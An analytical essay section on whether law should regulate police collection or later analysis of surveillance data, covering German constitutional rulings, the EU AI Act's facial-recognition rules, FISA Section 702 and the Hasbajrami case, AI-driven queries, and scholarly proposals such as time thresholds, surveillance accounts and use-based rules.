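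At a committee hearing on 21 September, experts disagreed about the bills. Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026) emphasises those who thought them unconstitutional and much too broad. The Bundestag's summary, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), reports views ranging from approval, sometimes with requests for changes, to complete rejection. Rohrbach (2026) had warned in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* ("ducking the questions of the digital age") that officers looking for a needle in a haystack might end up screening the whole hayloft. She also thinks the bills leave open important questions about discrimination, human control and access to the courts.

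All three German rulings bear on the face search. Under the 2008 ruling, an officer may generally look at a public photograph, as anyone may. But a face search compares the suspect with everyone whose pictures the system covers, and by the reasoning of the 2018 ruling, it would interfere with the rights of each of those people, even those who did not match. According to *Facial recognition technologies in the public sector*, the reasoning on number plates applies even more strongly to faces. The 2018 judges treated the plate check as less serious partly because it did not record anything as personal as a face.

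If officers then added the search results to an analysis platform, the 2023 factors would also apply, and the internet data would make the analysis more serious. Searching at any scale also requires somebody to hold a large database of faces taken from the web, which the EU's AI Act restricts. Jennissen (2026), in *KI für alle* ("AI for everyone"), writes that the new federal and state laws would turn the internet into a police database.

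A person whose holiday photograph turns up in such a search would have posted it openly and would probably never hear about the comparison. The police would have a stronger case for the power if the statute limited it to identifying suspects in serious crimes and required them to delete everything that did not match. Under the 2018 reasoning, the power would still need a specific justification.

In October 2026 the government answered questions from the opposition party AfD about how the planned analysis powers would protect the most intimate part of private life, which German constitutional law shields from all surveillance. The Bundestag's report on that answer, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (20 October 2026), still described the powers as planned.

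## Proposals to regulate analysis instead of collection

Germany's constitutional judges consider how much an analysis reveals when deciding what the police need to justify it. Legislators and scholars elsewhere have proposed other ways to control what officials do with data they already hold. Any such rule must specify which acts need approval and who can approve them. It must also give outsiders a way to find out when officials skip the approval. This has proved the hardest part to design, because a search leaves nothing for the public to see.

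### Faces under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats police facial recognition differently depending on when the comparison happens. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to counter an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes, such as murder and armed robbery, with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass its own law allowing these uses.

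A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Police must notify the national data protection authority of every use, so a regulator can compare the notices with the approvals. The Met could not run its hotspot deployments in London under these rules, because ordinary theft is not on the list and the Met's own officers approve its deployments.

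Police have more freedom when they search footage after the event. They can search for a particular suspect in any crime, but they need approval from a judge or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. They can request it up to 48 hours after starting. They need no approval for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. This exempts what is probably the most common search, putting a name to a face from a crime scene. Police must record each use in the case file and show the record to regulators on request. They may not search without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The Russian police's search for Glukhin would therefore have been unlawful, because his offence was only administrative.

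The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025. The approval rule for later searches is one of the duties for "high-risk" systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force six days before that date, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that include law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* reports that legislators wanted technical standards to be ready first. The approval rule is in the same chapter as duties that depend on those standards, although a judge hardly needs a technical standard to decide whether a search is necessary. Until December 2027, national law governs these searches, along with a 2016 directive that allows police to process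 biometric data only where strictly necessary.

The scale and immediacy of live use are sensible reasons for stricter rules, but timing is a poor measure of how much the police learn. A live scan at a station shows that a woman is there now, while a search of a year of the station's recordings shows when she travels, with whom, and on which days she stays at home.

Suppose police film a march on Saturday. To check the marchers' faces that afternoon, they would need a national law allowing it, a purpose on the permitted list and a judge's approval. If they wait until Monday to look for one known man who broke a window, they can start at once and ask for approval on Wednesday, even though the software must check everyone's face to find his. Legislators foresaw that police might wait a few minutes to escape the ban, so they count short delays as live, but they did not specify how many hours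 must pass before a search stops being live.

A distinction based on timing therefore shares part of the weakness of one based on visibility, since the lighter rules apply where the police can learn more. It is still better, because EU police will have to show a link to a crime even under the lighter rules, while a British officer who searches overt footage may need no authorisation. Both sets of EU rules apply only to the use of biometric data, so officers could trace the same marcher by his red jacket without triggering either.

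The AI Act also bans systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or from CCTV. The ban limits collection and has no exceptions. A regulator can detect a breach by finding the database, which is much easier than reconstructing a search. The wording covers the system that gathers the faces, but it is less clear whether it covers an officer who searches a database somebody else has already built.

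### Big Brother Watch and the stages of interception

In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was intercepting internet traffic in bulk. Campaign groups and journalists challenged the practice in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages, regardless of whether the surveillance was visible or when it took place. In the first stage, the agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a time. In the second, it applies selectors, such as an email address, to pick some of them out. In the third, analysts examine the selected communications. In the fourth, the agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them.

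The Court held that Article 8 applies at every stage and that the interference grows as the process goes on. It did not consider intercepting messages and immediately discarding most of them a very serious interference. The need for safeguards is greatest at the end, when officials analyse information about a particular person or an analyst reads the messages. An independent body must therefore approve the operation at the start, officials must assess at each stage whether it is necessary and proportionate, and somebody independent must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

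The judges found three faults in the British system, which Parliament had replaced by then. A government minister had approved the warrants instead of an independent body. The warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors. Analysts could also use a selector tied to an identifiable person without prior internal approval. The last two faults concerned how GCHQ searched messages it had already intercepted.

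The interception was covert throughout, so the case does not directly cover public footage. The idea that intrusion grows after collection still fits street cameras fairly well, because a camera films a crowd and a later search picks out one person. The stages are harder to separate when a language model does the analysis, because it can summarise every message as it arrives, possibly before the agency has selected or discarded anything. The Court's remark about analysing information on a particular person would presumably still apply, since it does not require a human reader.

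### A warrant to search messages the government already has

An American dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) also concerns whether searching intercepted messages needs its own warrant. Section 702 lets agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, and American phone and internet companies can be compelled to help. A special court, the FISA Court, approves the general procedures for up to a year. Agencies may not target Americans, but an American who emails a target can end up in the database, where FBI staff can search for her name or address.

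In *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained*, the NSA argues that searches using these terms "do not acquire any new information" and only help analysts review what the government has lawfully obtained. If that is right, regulating collection is enough.

Agron Hasbajrami's case tests proposals to regulate analysis instead of collection. Federal agents arrested Hasbajrami, a permanent resident, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. The government revealed only while he was serving his sentence that some of its evidence derived from warrantless Section 702 surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, follows the case through the courts.

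In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that if the government is lawfully intercepting a foreigner's emails, it doesn't need a warrant when an American turns out to be at the other end. But the judges thought that a later search of the stored emails for information about the American should count as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must itself be reasonable. They compared the emails to a phone that police lawfully seize during an arrest, which the Supreme Court had said police still need a warrant to search. They thought that without limits on searching, the programme would begin to look like a dragnet, and a query like a general warrant. They were less troubled by FBI searches of the Bureau's own files than by FBI searches of the much larger databases of intelligence agencies.

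The appeals court sent the case back to find out what the FBI had searched. In early 2025 the trial judge held that searching with a term linked to an American presumptively requires a warrant. Courts have recognised an exception for foreign intelligence, but the searches had taken place over many months, and the government had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it. Hasbajrami still lost, because agents in 2011 had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. The judge also treated the searches that returned nothing as harmless, so the government did not have to justify them.

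The FISA Court had held in 2024 that no warrant was needed. If the Second Circuit upholds the newer ruling, FBI staff could run a search that the FISA Court permits and then have a New York trial court exclude the evidence. The Second Circuit heard the second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group on Hasbajrami's side.

The government's best argument against a warrant rule is that it would stop the searches that produce the evidence for a warrant. Intelligence officials say they often search collected data for an American at the very start, to see whether a threat is real, when they may not yet have probable cause, the evidence a judge would need to see. Some of those searches also protect the American, for instance when a foreign spy is trying to recruit her. *FISA Section 702*, by campaigners at the Brennan Center, answers that investigators who wanted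 to eavesdrop on the same American directly would need a warrant or an individual FISA order, and should not be able to avoid that requirement by starting with a foreigner.

### The 2026 fight and the filters

In 2026 Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702, and the warrant question split both parties. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal (ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026)). The bill would have required the FBI to write a statement for searches about Americans and increased the penalties for abuse. The next day Congress approved only a six-week extension (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026)). Talks then broke down after President Trump picked a housing official, Bill Pulte, to lead the intelligence agencies, and Section 702 lapsed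 on 12 June for the first time since 2008.

Surveillance continued after Section 702's repeal because the FISA Court had approved another year of it in March, and under the transition rules that order stays in force until it expires (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Senator Ron Wyden, the best-known advocate of a warrant rule, opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

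The fight stems from a history of improper searches. Documents the government released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had run more than 278,000 of them between 2020 and early 2022, including searches for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the Capitol attack and donors to a congressional campaign. A 2024 law made the FBI record a reason for each search about an American and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must review every one of those searches within 180 days, according to ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence.

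Supporters of renewing Section 702 say this works. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader's office, cites the Justice Department's inspector general for the view that the 2024 reforms have succeeded. The FBI reported 7,413 searches about Americans in its latest yearly count, up from 5,518 a year earlier (Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026)). That is about 20 a day, which is not many for a national police force.

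The count includes only logged searches. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department overseers learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that could search Section 702 data for information about Americans without anyone counting or tracking the searches. The government published the FISA Court's opinion on the tool in September 2025 (ODNI 2025).

In its March 2026 opinion, the FISA Court apparently found a wider problem. The New York Times reported that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to process raw messages, according to The American Prospect (2026). WIRED reported that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records the law requires, according to VPNLab (2026). The judge still approved the programme for another year.

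Few people can check any of this because the opinion remains secret. Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that it described serious abuses, and set out the details in a classified letter. The deadline for publishing the opinion passed on 13 September, and EPIC sued for its release on 24 November. Auditors found the first filter, which is a point in favour of auditing. But the FBI had been subject to a rule on searches since well before then, and its staff still had a tool that returned the same messages under another name.

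### When a prompt replaces a query

Legislators wrote the search rules for people who type a name into a database. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1881a* summarizes the statute as defining a query as the use of search terms to retrieve stored data, and as requiring agencies to log the terms linked to Americans. An analyst with a language model may never type such a term. The campaign group Restore the Fourth gives the hypothetical example of an analyst who asks a chatbot to list every intercepted message with more than a 50% chance of containing evidence of terrorism. The model might return messages from dozens of Americans, and the log, if there is one, would contain only the analyst's one-sentence request, which names none of them.

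The table sets out how four uses of the same messages might fare under a rule of this kind.

| What happens | Does somebody use an American's name or address as a search term? | Does the system retrieve stored messages? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer types an American's email address | Yes | Yes |
| An officer asks who is raising money for a target, and the model looks up the likely Americans itself | The model does, the officer doesn't | Yes |
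| A model summarises each day's new messages and mentions the Americans in them | No | Arguably |
| A model trained on the messages answers a question about an American | Yes, in the question | Perhaps not |

Trained models fit the existing rules worst. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) examines Executive Order 12333, the presidential order behind much American intelligence work outside FISA. The order's rules assume that information moves in separate units that officials can tag, oversee and delete. Once a model has learned from a million messages, no single record contains the answer it gives, so an auditor has nothing to trace. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Faiza Patel (2026) notes that Congress has not addressed the use of AI on Section 702 data, and that if the FISA Court has analysed it, the analysis is classified.

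*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, proposes human observability as the threshold for regulating automated actions on this data. Software could sort and index messages freely, and the rules would apply once a person could see something about an American. This test would cover the daily summary and is easy to explain to analysts. Like the Dutch test, it has trouble with an agent that reads everything about a woman and gives the officer a one-word answer, or that puts her on a watchlist without showing anyone why. Congress could avoid some of this problem by defining a query by its result, so that any process that picks out an American's communications counts as a query, whether a person or software chose the search terms.

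### What scholars would put in place

Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, turned the mosaic theory into a draft statute in *Making the Most of United States v. Jones in a Surveillance Society* (2012). Police who watch a particular person in public for less than 20 minutes in total would need only a legitimate reason. They would need a court order based on reasonable suspicion for 20 minutes to 48 hours, and a warrant based on probable cause beyond that. He would have elected legislators approve surveillance of everyone in an area.

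The time thresholds are arbitrary, but Slobogin answers Kerr's complaint about the mosaic theory by arguing that arbitrary numbers are at least clear. The thresholds would also work for stored records if judges counted the period an officer asks to see. A limit on total surveillance time is harder to enforce. An officer who watches a man for 19 minutes on Monday may not know that a colleague did the same on Friday. To find out, someone has to keep a record of surveillance, which creates another file on the man.

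Other scholars want to limit the total amount of surveillance in a country. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court, ruling on the storage of everybody's phone records, told legislators to take account of all the data collections that already existed before adding new ones. The law professor Alexander Roßnagel (2010) called this an "overall surveillance account" (*Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*). Researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg later designed a barometer to measure it, which combines how often authorities use each power with how deeply it intrudes:

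total burden = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Here n is the number of times authorities use a power in a year and w is the weight for its intrusiveness. Suppose a state carries out 1,000 wiretaps, each with a weight of 100, and a million searches of license plate records, each with a weight of 1. The wiretaps add 100,000 to the total and the searches add a million. A legislature that looked only at the severity of each act would worry about the wiretaps. The total also reflects the effect of cheaper searches, which increase n but don't change w.

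The total depends on the weight given to each kind of surveillance, so a government could lower it by deciding that plate searches are harmless. A strict annual cap would also be awkward if the police used up their allowance before the end of the year. A duty to publish the total and debate it before passing a new power is more plausible.

*When Database Queries Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (Emily Berman, 2017) takes a third approach, under which a query may count as a search if it reveals something the government did not learn by collecting the data. Such a rule would apply equally whether software used a person's clothing, gait or face to find out where they went, and it would not need rewriting for each new sensor. The Dutch test of whether research is systematic and the German thresholds already work somewhat like this. The rule would be vaguer in practice than one based on the technology,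 since a police sergeant knows whether she is using facial recognition but may have to guess whether a query will reveal something new.

| Design | Trigger | Who approves | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, live use | Comparing faces in public as people pass | A judge or independent authority | Regulators check the notices police must send them |
| AI Act, later search | Looking for a suspect in recordings, after the first identification | A judge, or an authority subject to court review | Regulators ask for the case file |
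| Section 702 rules for the FBI | Using a term linked to an American | An FBI supervisor or lawyer | The Justice Department reviews the logged searches |
| Warrant rule in *Hasbajrami* | Using a term linked to an American | A judge | A defendant challenges the evidence, or an auditor finds a search without a warrant |
| Slobogin's statute | Total time spent watching one person | A judge, above 20 minutes | A defendant challenges the evidence |
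| Overall surveillance account | A proposal for a new power | Parliament | Published figures do not match the logs |

Almost every entry in the last column relies on a prosecution or on a log kept by the people it is meant to check. Nearly all of these proposals would miss a search that is never logged and never leads to a trial.

### The advisers who wanted to regulate use

The most prominent endorsement of moving the rules away from collection came in May 2014 from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and executives who advised President Obama. *Big Data and Privacy* urged policymakers to focus more on how people use data and less on its "collection and analysis". Use here means the moment when something happens that can harm somebody, such as a refusal of credit.

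The scientists thought limits on collection were becoming unworkable. Sensors gather data about people who never agreed to it, and hardly anyone reads the notices that ask for consent. Nobody can tell at the time of collection which data will later prove sensitive, because that depends on what people combine it with. A ban on collection would also prevent good uses along with bad ones. They expected software to help enforce the rules, for example by attaching permitted uses to the data and auditing what happened to it.

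This argument is stronger than it may sound for police data. Investigators searching for the gunman at Brown University needed recordings of cars that nobody had reason to suspect the day before, so no rule on collection could have picked out the right car in advance. Kerr, who strongly doubts the mosaic theory, made a related proposal for computers in *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015). Agents usually have to seize the whole machine to find the files they want, so he would allow the seizure and restrict their use of whatever falls outside the warrant.

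The Council's version would also have left analysis mostly unrestricted. That approach fits a company that builds a profile and never acts on it better than an intelligence agency, whose secret file can lead an official to refuse someone a job without her ever learning why. Most of the designs in the table apply earlier, at the search.

### Why critics don't trust rules on use

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, attacked the approach in *The Potemkinism of Privacy Pragmatism* (2014). Writing mainly about companies, he argued that rules on use alone would let them gather whatever they liked, while outsiders would struggle to see whether they kept to the limits. *Why Collection Matters* (Brookman and Hans, 2013) had already listed the dangers that begin with collection: thieves can steal the data, staff can abuse it, the holder can find new purposes for it, the government can demand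 it, and people who know they are being tracked may hold back from what they would otherwise say or do. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of privacy, later made a similar argument in *Deregulating Collection* (2017).

Most of these dangers apply to a police archive. Requiring officers to get a warrant to search plate records does nothing to stop a hacker, and does little to stop an officer who stalks a former partner, since he already knows he is breaking a rule. A similar rule for footage of marches would not reassure protesters much, since they could not see whether officers obeyed it.

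Auditing is the weakest part of these proposals, as the FBI's filters show. An inspector can count cameras or look for a database, but to check a search she needs a record of it, a meaningful stated reason and enough time to review them. Some officers enter only "investigation" as their reason in Flock's system, which leaves a log, but an inspector can't tell from it whether the search was justified.

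Governments also loosen rules on use once the data exists. In 2020, Singapore's ministers told the public that data from TraceTogether, the country's contact-tracing programme, would be used only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could obtain it for criminal investigations. The government then passed a law limiting police access to serious crimes, which still allowed far more than ministers had promised. The EU built its Eurodac fingerprint database to handle asylum claims, and later opened it to police investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The AI Act is a lesser example, because legislators postponed its approval rule for searching footage by 16 months while cameras continued to record.

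### What logs, judges and deletion can repair

Defenders of use rules can answer each of these points, though not equally well. Better logging would solve part of the audit problem. The system itself would have to log every tool's access to the data, and someone outside the agency would have to be able to read the log. With AI agents, the log would also need to show whose data the software examined and what conclusions it produced, because the officer's question may not reveal either. AI ought to make auditing cheaper, as it does searches, because auditors could search these logs by machine and spot, for example, an officer who looked up one woman's car forty times.

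Independent approval does more, since it stops some searches before they happen. The FBI's volume of 20 searches a day looks manageable, and some of the American bills require a warrant only to see the results, so an agent could first check whether the database held anything. If judges had to approve every search for local police forces that run thousands a day, approval would be slow or become a formality. Slobogin's lower standard for short periods is one way to reserve judges for the searches that reveal the most. Staff who do not regard what they are doing as a search, though, will not seek approval.

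Deletion answers the objection that somebody will loosen the rules later, because no future government can search footage that no longer exists. It also limits what a thief or a dishonest officer can find. But deletion is a limit on storage, so defenders of use rules who rely on it concede part of the critics' case. It can also destroy evidence that police need later, as when they delete plate records after 21 days and somebody finds a body in the fifth week. Deleting records does not affect a model already trained on them.

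### Rules at both ends

The case for regulating both collection and analysis is that the two kinds of rule fail for different reasons, so each limits the damage when the other fails. Limits on collection and storage fail when officials obtain the data another way, for example by buying it, or when a camera that the public accepted gets new software. Limits on analysis fail when officials hide the search, rename it or change the law.

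Under Virginia's 21-day storage limit, an officer in Norfolk who ignored every rule on searching could, by a rough estimate, have found only about 80 of the cameras' 526 sightings of Lee Schmidt at any one time. Those 80 are still enough to work out where Schmidt lives and when he leaves for work, so a storage limit cannot replace a warrant. But they reveal much less than a record of his whole spring would, and an inspector can check compliance with the limit by looking at the date of the oldest record.

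Legislators can regulate both collection and analysis by relaxing the limits on one where the limits on the other are strict. This could avoid the usual objection to regulating both, which is that police would be restricted twice, in the data they may keep and in the searches they may run. A force that keeps license plate records for three days, and can therefore learn little from them, might reasonably search them with a supervisor's approval. A force could choose to keep them for a year, but would then need a judge's approval to search them.
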